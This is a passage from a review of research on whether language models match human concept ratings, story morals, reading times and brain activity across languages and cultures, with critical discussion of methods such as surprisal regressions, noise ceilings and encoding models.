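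Xu and colleagues tested only English and name this as a limitation. They suggest that the findings might generalize, because verbs of movement also activate motor areas in the brains of French and German speakers. But the location of a brain response is weak evidence of how people would rate thousands of words, and French and German are both European languages related to English.

Xu and colleagues also widened the question in their prompts, asking how strongly "human beings" experience each thing, because the models had generated objections about having no body. The original raters had answered for themselves. Xu and colleagues describe the models' answers as reflecting "the collective conceptual representation of humans", but every human rating in the comparison was of an English word.

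Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 models with people on object concepts, but the main text of their paper describes the people only as online participants and doesn't give their languages or countries. It quotes the question participants answered in English, and the researchers prompted the models only in English. They rotated, shifted and scaled each model's map of the objects to fit the map based on people's answers as closely as possible, then calculated how much of the variance in the human map it explained. The best models explained roughly half.

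The task resembles the triads of Atari and colleagues, in which people in WEIRD societies tended to pair things by category and people in other societies more often paired them by use. Studdiford and colleagues found that instruction tuning was the best predictor of a high score, and that it drew objects in the same category closer together and pushed categories apart. This would help a model match people who sort by category. If the participants were mostly from WEIRD societies, part of the benefit of tuning could come from shared culture. The effect may be small, though, because three objects picked at random from a list that includes a lion, a banjo and a car will rarely include two that people use together.

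### The morals of stories

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used a task that requires more interpretation, in 14 languages. They took a Wikipedia plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries and machine-translated each one into all 14 languages. Three online participants read each version and wrote the moral of the story, producing 588 morals. Participants had to be fluent in the language and live in a matching region. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models wrote morals for the same summaries, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the country.

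Wu and Piper turned each moral into an embedding and measured the similarity between morals as the cosine between their embeddings. Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. The average was only 0.011 higher for people who shared a language, a difference that was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054).

On this measure, people's language background made little difference to the moral they found, so shared culture could do little to raise a model's score. But the difference could be larger than it looks, because individuals disagreed so much that three morals per story and language may be too few to show what is typical of a group. The figure of 0.42 is also hard to interpret. Even morals for unrelated stories can be somewhat similar, and the share that is specific to a language can't be calculated from this figure,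 as it can from correlations. In a separate survey with more than 2,100 choices between two morals, readers slightly preferred those by people of their own language and region.

GPT-4o and Gemini wrote story morals that were closer to a typical person's than those written by another speaker of the same language. The models' morals also varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Wu and Piper suggest that the larger models produce something like the average of many human answers. Models' predictions of everyday norms show much the same pattern.

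A high score in every language therefore doesn't mean that a model represents stories as people do. GPT-4o sorted the morals by ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and found none of these values in 36% of the human morals and 3% of the models'. With Gemini as the judge, the figures were much lower, at 4.8% and 0.1%, but the human share was again higher. People often wrote something less conventional, such as "Fate takes strange paths." Readers still preferred the models' morals to the human ones.

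The embeddings may also have a language bias. Wu and Piper averaged over three embedding models. Two, including LaBSE, are multilingual. Developers build such models to give a sentence and its translation nearly the same embedding. This lets researchers compare Hebrew with Korean, but it could also remove differences in connotation that are part of culture. The third model works only in English, so GPT-4o first translated all the morals, which could have made the human morals more alike and more like GPT-4o's own. Embeddings also tend to be less accurate in languages with little training text, which would make people who write in those languages look more different than they are. Wu and Piper adjusted for the embedding model and the pair of languages, but they acknowledge that they did not check the similarity scores against human judgments of these morals.

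### Are Western norms the wrong yardstick?

*Position: Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends abandoning comparisons of this kind. It argues that the human data come from narrow, typically Western populations, although culture affects both how people think and what they think about. On this view, a model trained on text from around the world should not be expected to think like one small group. The paper adds that small changes to the prompt can alter a model's answers, whereas the benchmarks were meant to measure stable structures in human minds. It attributes contradictory findings to these problems and calls for tests designed for language models.

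*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares models with human typicality ratings that the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published in 1973 and 1975. In these ratings, a robin is a typical bird and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash. The paper describes the ratings as capturing "deep cognitive patterns". Some of these patterns may hold widely, but which birds and fruits seem typical must depend partly on which ones people see and eat.

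The objection to treating such data as universal is sound, and the triad results support it. The claim about training text is weaker, because English dominates the training text of many models, including Chinese ones. An English benchmark can therefore make these models look more human-like than they are, whereas it would make a good model trained on balanced text look worse than it is.

Some evidence supports the point about prompts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three standard tasks to map how people and models organize concepts. A single model's maps differed more across tasks than people's did. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason to distrust a score from only one task. It is a weaker reason to abandon human data, since researchers can use several tasks and prompts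 and report how much the score varies.

One reply is that norms remain valid for claims about the population that supplied them. The Glasgow ratings are good evidence of how English speakers at one university rate words, and a model that matches the ratings has matched those speakers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) partly support this reply in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, although they are critical of using human tests on AI. They point out that a psychological test is calibrated to a specific population, and that researchers have to establish what it measures before they apply it to anything else. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) are more permissive in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They consider human abilities a reasonable place to start looking for abilities in models, provided that researchers don't require models to resemble humans.

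The reply is right, but it supports a narrower claim than many researchers want to make. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Xu and colleagues, says that well-validated norms offer an "essential glimpse into key facets of human cognition". Researchers in this field usually validate norms by checking that one set of English ratings agrees with another, which shows that the ratings are reliable but not that speakers of other languages would give the same ones. The narrower claim also requires knowing who the raters were. A researcher can limit a conclusion about the Glasgow norms to young English speakers in Scotland, but the main text of the 77-model study doesn't give enough information to do the same for its participants.

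## Does a model's word prediction fit readers of every language background?

Ratings and survey answers depend on how people understand the question, but reading times can be measured without asking one, by using a camera to track participants' eyes as they read. Language models already work by predicting the next word, so researchers can compare a model with readers without prompting it to act as a participant.

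### How researchers score the fit

A word has higher surprisal when the model assigns it a lower probability. In the earlier example about a girl flying something in the park, "kite" had a surprisal of about 0.3 bits and "drone" about 6.6. If readers slow down by 3 milliseconds per bit, they should spend roughly 20 milliseconds longer on "drone" than on "kite".

Long words and rare words also take longer to read, and they tend to be less predictable. Researchers therefore start with a baseline regression that predicts reading times from word length and frequency, then add surprisal. For each word, a regression gives a bell curve of likely reading times. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the curve's height at the reader's actual time, and the alignment score is the increase in log-likelihood from adding surprisal.

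Suppose a reader spends 210 milliseconds on "kite" and 240 on "drone". The baseline regression predicts 225 for both, so it misses each by 15. With surprisal, the predictions are 215 and 235, which miss by 5. If both curves have a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the gain per word is

(15² − 5²) / (2 × 50²) = 0.04

The observed times are then about 4% more likely under the second regression. The gain also depends on how noisy the reading times are and how much the baseline already explains, so a larger gain for one group of readers doesn't necessarily mean that the model's word predictions are closer to theirs.

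### Eleven languages

Most of the early evidence came from native English speakers reading English. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test beyond English in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*. They used MECO, a collection of eye-movement recordings from native speakers of different languages reading the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in their own language. The 11 languages were Korean, Turkish, Hebrew, Finnish and seven Indo-European ones. They computed surprisal with a single multilingual model, mGPT, and with separate models trained on each language's Wikipedia.

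Surprisal from mGPT improved predictions of gaze duration (the time a reader spends on a word before first looking away from it) in all 11 languages. Readers slowed down by 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, and the gain in log-likelihood was 0.012 to 0.040 per word. Results for the single-language models were similar but less consistent, especially when each model was trained on only 30 million tokens.

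de Varda and Marelli (2022), in *The Effects of Surprisal across Languages*, used the same recordings and a different kind of model, which fills in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. According to Wilcox and colleagues, that study found no significant effect on gaze duration in four of 12 languages, including English. They blame the model, because readers have not yet read the words that follow. This is a convincing objection, since many other studies have found the effect in English.

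The gain was highest in Russian and Dutch and lower in Spanish, English and Hebrew. The amount of training text is probably not the main reason for these differences, because a similar pattern appeared when every language had 30 million tokens of training text. There is no obvious linguistic reason either. Italian and Spanish are closely related, but the gain was high in Italian and low in Spanish.

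In the U and C model, slowing down at improbable words looks like part of U, while the probabilities belong to C. A Korean reader's expectations come from Korean, and the model also had to learn Korean to predict them. The study therefore supports a general relation between prediction and reading, but it doesn't show that the predictions of a model trained on English match the expectations of readers everywhere. The evidence for U is also limited, because each of the four non-Indo-European families is represented by one language, and all the readers live in industrialized societies with long traditions of writing.

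### Chinese, and the size of the model

Chinese, which was not among the 11 languages, once looked like an exception. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times. One of them used small datasets and two models, GPT-2 and mGPT, that were not trained mainly on Chinese.

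Zhu and colleagues trained models of five sizes on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested them on recordings of people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages. Surprisal improved the predictions for all three kinds of text at every model size. The earlier null result was therefore probably due to weak data and unsuitable models rather than anything about Chinese readers. The effect is still small, with surprisal and total reading time correlating at no more than 0.23 in the news recordings.

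The table gives the gain in log-likelihood for total reading time, which includes time spent rereading a word. Each gain is a sum over all observations, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Chinese text | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

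The largest model had the best fit for the novel and by far the worst for the encyclopedia-style passages. Earlier, in *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) tested 111 models in each of English and Japanese and found that better word prediction did not always mean a better fit to Japanese readers. Later studies found that in English, too, the largest models fit reading times worse than smaller ones.

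One proposed explanation is that readers respond mainly to short, familiar sequences of words, while large models also learn more complex patterns. Zhu and colleagues found only partial support for this. During training, the largest model's surprisal values moved away from simple three-word statistics by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports. The model's fit to total reading time then fell from its peak on both texts, by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news reports.

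Genre may matter, but there was only one novel, so its other features could also be responsible. A researcher who compared an English novel with Chinese encyclopedia articles could easily mistake a difference between texts for a difference between languages.

### The same English text, different readers

Comparing languages changes the text, the readers and often the model at once. Studies of people who read English as a second language keep the text the same and change the reader's background. This rules out translation as an explanation for differences between groups, but not proficiency or reading speed. *CELER* (Berzak, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people took 20% longer per sentence in their second language and made 21% more fixations (pauses of the eye between movements).

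CELER is a dataset of eye movements from 69 native English speakers and 296 people whose first language is Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish, recorded as they read sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Berzak and Levy (2023) used it in *Eye Movement Traces of Linguistic Knowledge in Native and Non-Native Reading* to compare the effects of GPT-2 surprisal with those of word frequency.

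Berzak and Levy found that rare words and surprising words each slowed second-language readers more than native readers, but the difference was larger for rare words. When they adjusted for reading speed, only the difference for rare words remained. In total reading time, surprisal had a larger effect than frequency on native readers, while the reverse was true of second-language readers. This makes sense if people need a lot of experience with a language before they can use context to predict its words.

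Proficiency, measured with a test of listening and grammar, accounted for much of the contrast. The most proficient second-language readers were almost indistinguishable from native readers. Less proficient readers slowed down more at rare and surprising words, but at the lowest proficiency levels these effects levelled off or shrank, possibly because people who found the newspaper too difficult began to skim. The result of a study that pools all second-language readers could therefore depend on how good those readers' English is.

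Berzak and Levy point out that GPT-2's probabilities may estimate learners' expectations less accurately than native speakers'. If so, a shared-culture effect would make the model fit native readers better. Their simulations suggest that learners' more limited experience of English would not by itself produce the results, but Berzak and Levy do not settle on a cause.

Aoyama and Schneider (2024), in *Modeling Nonnative Sentence Processing with L2 Language Models*, trained a small model only on English and tested it on the same recordings. Adding surprisal to the baseline raised log-likelihood by roughly 0.001 per word for native English speakers and 0.02 for Japanese speakers. The native speakers' score was probably lower because the baseline already predicted their times much better and left less for surprisal to explain, so it isn't good evidence that English-trained models fit native speakers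 worst. The baseline also included word length and position but not frequency. Since frequency affects second-language readers more, some of the Japanese speakers' gain is probably due to frequency rather than surprisal.

Comparisons within one group of readers avoid this problem, and they show that the best amount of training depends on who is reading. The English model fit native speakers best after about 2.4 billion words of training. It fit second-language readers best after 0.8 to 1.2 billion words, and its fit to them then worsened rapidly. A researcher who used native speakers to choose the most human-like stage of training would therefore choose a stage that is too late for second-language readers.

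Model fit also varies among readers with the same first language. Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, tested five models on 61 native German speakers and found that all five were a better fit for people with lower verbal intelligence scores. If one language group in a study consists of students at a selective university and another does not, part of the difference in fit may not be due to language background.

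### Models that learn another language first

If a reader's first language affects how they read English, a model trained first on that language should predict their reading better. Aoyama and Schneider tested this by training each model on one of six languages and then on English. During the English stage, they updated only the parts of the model that handle vocabulary, so that it would learn English words but keep the grammatical patterns of its first language, as a human learner might.

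Matching the model's first language to the reader's made no reliable difference. For instance, the model that had started with Spanish was not consistently the best predictor for Spanish speakers. The reader's first language affected the score far more than the model's did, though the baseline problem explains much of that.

In *Beetle*, Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) trained 285 bilingual models, some on an even mixture of English and another language from the start and others on the other language first. For readers from seven language backgrounds, the models trained on English later fit gaze durations better than those trained on the even mixture. The benefit was weaker for Chinese readers than for Dutch and German ones.

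The evenly trained models had the best English grammar. In the smallest training condition, they scored 61.6% on a test where guessing gives 50%, compared with 56.3% for the best of the other schedules. So better English did not bring a better fit to people still learning it. But the models trained on English later also got less of it, as little as 10% of their training text instead of 50%. Salhan and colleagues report that overall proficiency doesn't explain the benefit. Even so, to show that the particular first language matters, researchers would need to test, for example, German readers against models trained first on Turkish or Chinese.

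Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) made that comparison in *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*. They trained each model on English and one of 11 other languages, and unlike Aoyama and Schneider, they kept updating the whole network. They tested the models on MECO recordings of people from many countries reading the same 12 English texts. To compare a matched model with a mismatched one trained on the same amount of English, they put the surprisal values from both into one regression and calculated how much each set added to the other.

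| Reading measure | Gain from matched model | Gain from mismatched model | Matched gain significant | Mismatched gain significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on a word | 1.07 | 1.33 | 17% | 23% |
| Gaze duration | 3.23 | 1.78 | 55% | 30% |
| Time before moving past the word, including rereading | 3.32 | 1.69 | 54% | 31% |
| Total time on the word | 6.53 | 4.00 | 77% | 64% |

Matching gave a benefit on three of the four measures, but not on first fixation. For readers whose first language uses a non-Latin script, the benefit appeared only in the two measures that include rereading. Issam and colleagues also compared the matched bilingual models with models trained only on English. On the same three measures, the bilingual models fit second-language readers better but had almost no advantage for native English speakers. One would expect this if the bilingual models had picked up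 something specific to second-language reading.

In the two measures that include rereading, the benefit over the English-only models was largest for intermediate readers, who scored 65% to 80% on a vocabulary test, and fell towards zero for those who scored above 90%. Beginners may predict too little from context for their first language to affect their predictions, while advanced readers predict English much as native speakers do.

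This is the best evidence so far that matching a model's language history to the reader's improves the fit, but the improvement is tiny. The gains in the table are sums over thousands of observations, and even the largest comes to less than 0.001 per observation. Mismatched models also improved the fit in many cases, so part of the matched gain must come from having a second model. Issam and colleagues trained each model only once, so it is unknown how much another random starting point would have changed the results.

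A large difference was hardly possible, because the bilingual models' surprisal values for the English texts correlated with each other at more than 0.94. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), which used mGPT to study Spanish reading, similarly reports a correlation of 0.95 between surprisal values based on the whole preceding passage and those based on only three words. Models can therefore use quite different information to make predictions and still produce very similar surprisal values.

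The two tests of matching are less contradictory than they look. Aoyama and Schneider examined only gaze duration, used much smaller models and compared the models' scores separately, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. For a researcher using an English-trained model to predict how people read English, measuring the readers' proficiency is probably more important than finding a model that also knows their first language.

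## Does the match between models and brains depend on the training language?

Surprisal summarizes a model's predictions with one number per word. An encoding model instead uses the network's many internal activations to predict activity across the brain, so the training language could affect the results in more ways than it could with reading times.

Until recently, almost all of this research paired English listeners with models trained mostly on English. Several newer studies have used other combinations of listener language and training language, and most of them use the same recordings.

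### One story in three languages

The recordings come from 112 people who listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince* in their native language while in a scanner. Cornell University in the United States scanned 49 English speakers, Jiangsu Normal University in China scanned 35 Mandarin speakers, and the NeuroSpin centre in France scanned 28 French speakers. Each audiobook lasts about an hour and a half and is divided into nine parts, which begin and end at the same points of the story in every language. The scanner took an image every two seconds using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag a few seconds behind the activity of nerve cells.

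People with different native languages use much the same parts of the brain to understand speech, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers call these areas the language network. MIT News describes a 2022 study that extended the basic findings about the network from English to a broad range of languages. But sharing these areas doesn't show whether an English speaker and a Chinese speaker represent the same content there.

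### A Chinese model reverses the pattern

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, gave seven models the text of the story in all three languages. For each listener, they fitted an encoding model on eight parts of the story and predicted brain activity during the ninth, repeating this with each part as the test. They divided the correlations by each language's noise ceiling. The ceilings were only 0.25 for English, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for French, so a score of 0.85 for English listeners is a raw correlation of 0.21.

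| Model | Main training language | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | English | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| mBERT | multilingual | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| XLM-R | multilingual | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| BLOOM-7B | multilingual | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | multilingual | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

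LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan2-7B have the same architecture and about 7 billion parameters each. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was English, and roughly 55% of Baichuan2's was Chinese. LLaMA-2 fits the brain activity of English listeners far better than that of Chinese listeners, and Baichuan2 does the reverse.

The survey research had no comparison like this. The comparison also avoids a problem with the dataset, where each group was scanned on a different machine. A noisier scanner or a dull narrator could lower the scores for Chinese listeners, but it would lower them for both models and could not change which model scored higher.

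The two models still differ in more than their main language, because different companies built them and chose text of different kinds and quality. The 55% is also an estimate, though Guo and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of their analysis with values from 40% to 70%. They had no comparable French model, so the reversal comes from a single pair of models.

The gap was wider in some parts of the language network than in others. In the inferior frontal gyrus, which researchers associate with grammar, LLaMA-2's score fell from 0.80 for English listeners to 0.32 for Chinese listeners. In the posterior temporal lobe, which they associate with word meaning, it fell from 0.91 to 0.59. Guo and colleagues conclude that the universal part of the match is mainly about meaning. That is plausible, but the score in the temporal region still fell by about a third, so the match there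 is hardly universal. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a weaker signal in the frontal region could produce the same contrast.

Guo and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of grammatical similarity between languages. According to Grambank, a database of grammatical features, English and French differ on 21% of features, French and Chinese on 44%, and English and Chinese on 48%. In models with one dominant language, scores fell as grammatical distance grew, even after adjusting for the share of training text. But three languages provide only three distances, which leaves about one degree of freedom for testing the trend. They call it a descriptive pattern that needs testing on more languages.

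The individual scores are mixed on whether models better match listeners whose language has similar grammar to the training language. According to Meta, French and Chinese each made up no more than 0.2% of LLaMA-2's training text, yet the model scored 0.70 for French listeners and 0.50 for Chinese ones, so French's resemblance to English apparently helped. Grammar may be the reason, but French also shares an alphabet and thousands of words with English. Baichuan2 scored higher for English listeners than for French ones, although French is slightly closer to Chinese in grammar than English is.

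### Chinese words in pieces

A tokenizer built mainly for English breaks Chinese words into many fragments. LLaMA-2 uses an average of 3.8 tokens per Chinese word in the story, while Baichuan2 uses 1.6. XLM-R uses 2.4 tokens per Chinese word and 1.4 per English word.

This affects where in a network the best match appears. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which revises the list of numbers for every token, and the middle layers usually predict brain activity best. Guo and colleagues found that the best layer came an estimated 1.8 layers later for Chinese listeners than for English ones. When they adjusted for the number of tokens per word, the shift shrank to 0.7 layers, a reduction of about 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 76%). Without this adjustment, a researcher could easily take the larger shift as a sign that Chinese requires deeper processing.

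This is likely because the network has to reassemble a word before it can represent its meaning. Baichuan2, which keeps most Chinese words nearly whole, reached its peak earlier for Chinese than for English. Guo and colleagues treat the 60% as an upper bound, because the number of tokens in a word also correlates with how much information the word carries.

They made this adjustment only for the position of the best layer, not for the scores. The tokenizer could therefore also explain some of LLaMA-2's drop from 0.85 to 0.50. For models of this type, they used the internal state at a word's last token, which may be a poor summary of a word split into four tokens.

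### Less shared culture, or just poor Chinese?

In these experiments the model reads the listeners' own language, so its score with Chinese listeners depends on how well it understands Chinese. If an American with a month of Chinese lessons listened to the Chinese audiobook in a scanner, her brain activity would match that of Chinese listeners poorly, mostly because she couldn't follow the story. We would learn little from this about whether she thinks differently about foxes and roses.

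The U and C model shows how large this effect can be. If Chinese listeners' activity were 0.8 U and 0.2 noise, a model with the same mix would correlate with it at 0.80. A model that could follow only some of the text, and so had 0.3 U and 0.7 noise, would correlate at 0.49. This difference is about the size of LLaMA-2's drop and arises without any C.

Some of Guo and colleagues' results support this explanation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text (2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits). Models with higher perplexity in a language tended to have lower brain scores for speakers of that language, with a correlation of −0.62 across all the models and −0.78 among the English-dominated ones.

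The multilingual models also fit this pattern. Only about 9% of XLM-R's training text was Chinese, but it scored 0.82 for Chinese listeners. Qwen2.5 did slightly better for Chinese listeners than for English ones, although its training text was probably mostly English. To match a language's speakers, a model seems to need enough training text in that language, but not a majority.

Baichuan2's English score of only 0.59 is harder to explain by lack of skill. If 55% of its training text was Chinese, much of the rest was probably English, and a far smaller share of Chinese was enough for XLM-R. Baichuan2 should therefore be able to read a children's book in English. The dominant training language may have an effect beyond competence, but one score from one model is weak evidence for it.

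### Predicting other people's brains

Researchers can avoid the problem of skill by giving each model text only in the language it was trained on. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) did this in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* with three versions of BERT, an older kind of model that learns by filling in missing words. One version was trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French.

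Zada and colleagues matched 1,649 sentences across the three transcripts of *The Little Prince*. They ran the English text through the English BERT and fitted an encoding model to predict an English listener's brain activity from BERT's internal states. They then used the encoding model to predict activity for a held-out part of the story, and compared the predictions with the activity of Chinese and French listeners during the same sentences. They used no Chinese or French data to fit the encoding model.

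The predictions worked across much of the language network and in areas that respond to the course of a narrative. They scored slightly lower than predictions for other listeners of the same language. The differences were reliable only in the early auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus, which probably process the sounds of a particular language.

Zada and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.974 between two maps of the brain. One map shows how well the predictions work at each point within a language, and the other shows how well they work across languages. If three regions scored 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 within a language but 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 across languages, the maps would correlate perfectly even though every score had halved. The 0.974 therefore shows that the predictions work in the same places, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how well they work.

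The transfer is good evidence for shared meaning because translating a story from English into Chinese changes the sounds, the word order and nearly all the words, but preserves the meaning of the sentences. Zada and colleagues also removed the effects of loudness, the rate of words and syllables, and head movement, so the encoding model could not succeed just by tracking when the narrator was speaking.

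People's brain responses to a story are similar across languages even when they are compared directly, without a model. Zada and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Honey and colleagues in which English speakers who knew no Russian listened to a Russian story. Their brain activity matched that of Russian listeners only in the auditory cortex. When each group heard the story in its own language, the two groups' activity matched in temporal, frontal and parietal areas.

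The models had less in common than the brain maps might suggest. Zada and colleagues rotated one BERT's internal states to fit another's on half of the sentences, then compared the two on the other half. The average correlation was 0.115 higher than for untrained networks, and 0.154 higher in the best layers. The three networks, which had learned from separate text, developed some common structure, but most of what each had learned did not line up after rotation.

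### What the common story contributes

Using a single story probably makes the shared part look larger than it would be for language in general. All 112 people heard the same events in the same order. Brain activity may change when a conversation starts, a new character appears or the mood turns sad, and an encoding model that captured only such changes would work in any language. The experiment also holds constant much of what C would normally include, such as which topics people talk about and what they say about them.

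Zada and colleagues mention two other features of the book that could reduce differences between languages. Its language is simple because it was written for children and young adults, and its translators tried to preserve the meaning of the French original. The listeners were also similar, since they came from university communities and the groups' average ages were between 19 and 25. If each group had heard people from its own country arguing about religion or family duties, the encoding models might have transferred much less well.

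A further analysis by Zada and colleagues covers 58 languages but only the same three groups of listeners. They had GPT-4o translate the English text into 55 other languages and gave all the versions to mBERT, a BERT trained on about 100 languages. The more mBERT's states for a language resembled its states for English, the better they predicted English listeners' brain activity, with a correlation of 0.87. This result mostly reflects how mBERT arranges its languages, rather than how brains handle related languages, because regression weights fitted to English states will naturally work better on states that resemble them.

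### Twenty-one languages

The common story can't explain all of the evidence. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) used existing brain recordings of people listening to a short passage in their native language, with 12 languages in total. For each of 20 multilingual models, the researchers fitted an encoding model on 11 of the languages and predicted activity in the language network for the twelfth. The predictions were better than chance, even across language families.

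De Varda and colleagues then scanned speakers of nine more languages and tried to predict their brain activity with encoding models fitted to other datasets, some of them from people reading unrelated English sentences. The predictions still worked, so the transfer doesn't require the same story or even the same sensory modality. Word length and frequency did not account for the transfer, and the researchers found no evidence that similar grammar or similar sounds did either, which leaves meaning as the most likely explanation.

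Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, found these results compelling overall but questioned several choices in the analysis. Nastase also worked on the Zada study. De Varda and colleagues had only two or three participants per language and averaged their data across the whole language network into a single series of measurements. They also excluded participants whose activity did not correlate positively with that of others who heard the same language, and about a third of these correlations were negative. Such steps make noisy data usable but hide any differences between regions and between people.

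The researchers located each person's language network using a task in English, which worked because the participants were fluent in English. Nastase also suspects that this could favour parts of the brain that respond to both languages, and so make the results look more universal.

Fluency in English also matters apart from the task. If all the participants know English, they share a second language even though their native languages differ. In the TOEFL essays, first-language associations were weaker among people who wrote English well. The brains of people who know no English might be harder to predict from English data. Since every model in the study was multilingual, the results can't show what happens when a model's training text comes mostly from one language.

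### Disabling parts of a model

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, returned to the *Little Prince* recordings to look for the parts of a model that produce the match with the brain. They took six models from the LLaMA-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families and trained each further on novels in English, Chinese or French. They rated a parameter as important for a language if it was large and training on that language kept pushing it to change. They then zeroed the 1% of parameters with the highest total importance across the three languages.

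Disabling the shared parameters reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32% on average. This doesn't show that 60% of the match is universal, because the damage also destroyed the models' ability to handle language at all. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, which is worse than if it had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability. A model in that state predicts brain activity badly for all listeners, whatever their language. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing this damage with other damage that hurts the model's language ability equally.

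Disabling the parameters that were especially important for one language had a much smaller effect, but the result is more informative because the models still worked. In one of the Mistral models, disabling the English, French or Chinese parameters reduced the scores most for speakers of that language. Disabling the English or French parameters also affected scores for speakers of the other language more than scores for Chinese speakers. These comparisons use one model and one set of recordings, so differences in developer, tokenizer or scanner can't have caused the results.

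Poorer skill could be an explanation, since a model without its French parameters is presumably worse at French. The choice of novels may also matter. The English books were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, while the Chinese ones included *Dream of the Red Chamber* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, so some of the "Chinese" parameters may reflect classical Chinese fiction more than the Chinese language.

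Cui and colleagues describe the scores of all six intact models, including LLaMA-2-7B, as broadly comparable in the language regions across English, French and Chinese listeners. This is hard to reconcile with the large gap that Guo and colleagues found. Cui and colleagues used only the last layer and did not divide by a noise ceiling, which may explain part of the difference. But the ceilings for the three languages were almost the same, so dividing by them can't turn similar scores into scores as different as 0.85 and 0.50. Until someone reconciles the two analyses, the direction of the training-language effect is more trustworthy than its size.

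### Mostly the meanings of single words?

The match between models and brains may carry over so well between languages because it depends on fairly broad information. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) divided the whole brain into 416 regions and fitted encoding models for the same three groups of listeners. The regions whose activity the models could predict overlapped substantially across the languages and included deep structures such as the amygdala.

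Yang and colleagues also compared mBERT with FastText, which gives a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears and so doesn't distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as mBERT in all three languages. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged mBERT, because it received only the current sentence, about 15 words on average, and context may add little in a simple story. In English, mBERT's last layer did add some information to the model's own context-free word representations in 46 brain regions.

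If the match between models and brains comes mostly from the general meanings of single words, the brain results fit the evidence from text and ratings that languages are more alike in broad dimensions of meaning than in fine distinctions. Brain scans are so noisy that broad distinctions may be most of what an encoding model can detect. An English-trained model could then predict Chinese listeners' brain activity fairly well but rate the similarity of two words quite differently than those listeners would.

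Some of the overlap between languages may not concern meaning. Yang and colleagues found the highest scores in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound, although their models received only text. The encoding models were probably using the timing of the words, which is similar whenever someone reads aloud. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found the correlation with brain activity only in models trained on human language.

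Yang and colleagues also warn against attributing the remaining differences between the groups to the languages themselves. The models' training text, the tokenizers, the translations, the narrators and the scanners differed too.

### A large shared part and a smaller one that follows the language

Guo and colleagues found that training language strongly affected the match, and Zada and colleagues found that the match hardly depended on language, but the two studies tested different things. Guo and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 on a language it had barely learned. Zada and colleagues gave each BERT model the language it was trained on, then tested whether what it had learned also predicted brain activity in speakers of another language. Both results make sense if a model has to learn at least one language well before it can match anyone's brain activity, and if much of what it then matches is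 the same in all three groups of speakers.

Guo and colleagues also used XLM-R, which handles English, French and Chinese well, to fit encoding models to English listeners and test them on the other two groups. These encoding models scored 0.62 of the noise ceiling for French listeners and 0.47 for Chinese listeners, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for encoding models fitted to the same language group. As a rough estimate, 77% of the French score and 57% of the Chinese score carried over from English.

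The true shared part is probably larger, because testing an encoding model fitted to English listeners on speakers of another language changes the person and the scanner as well as the language. Nastase raised the same concern about the 21-language study, where the tests across languages were also tests across people. Zada and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their predictions with other people's activity both within and across languages, and the scores dropped only slightly.

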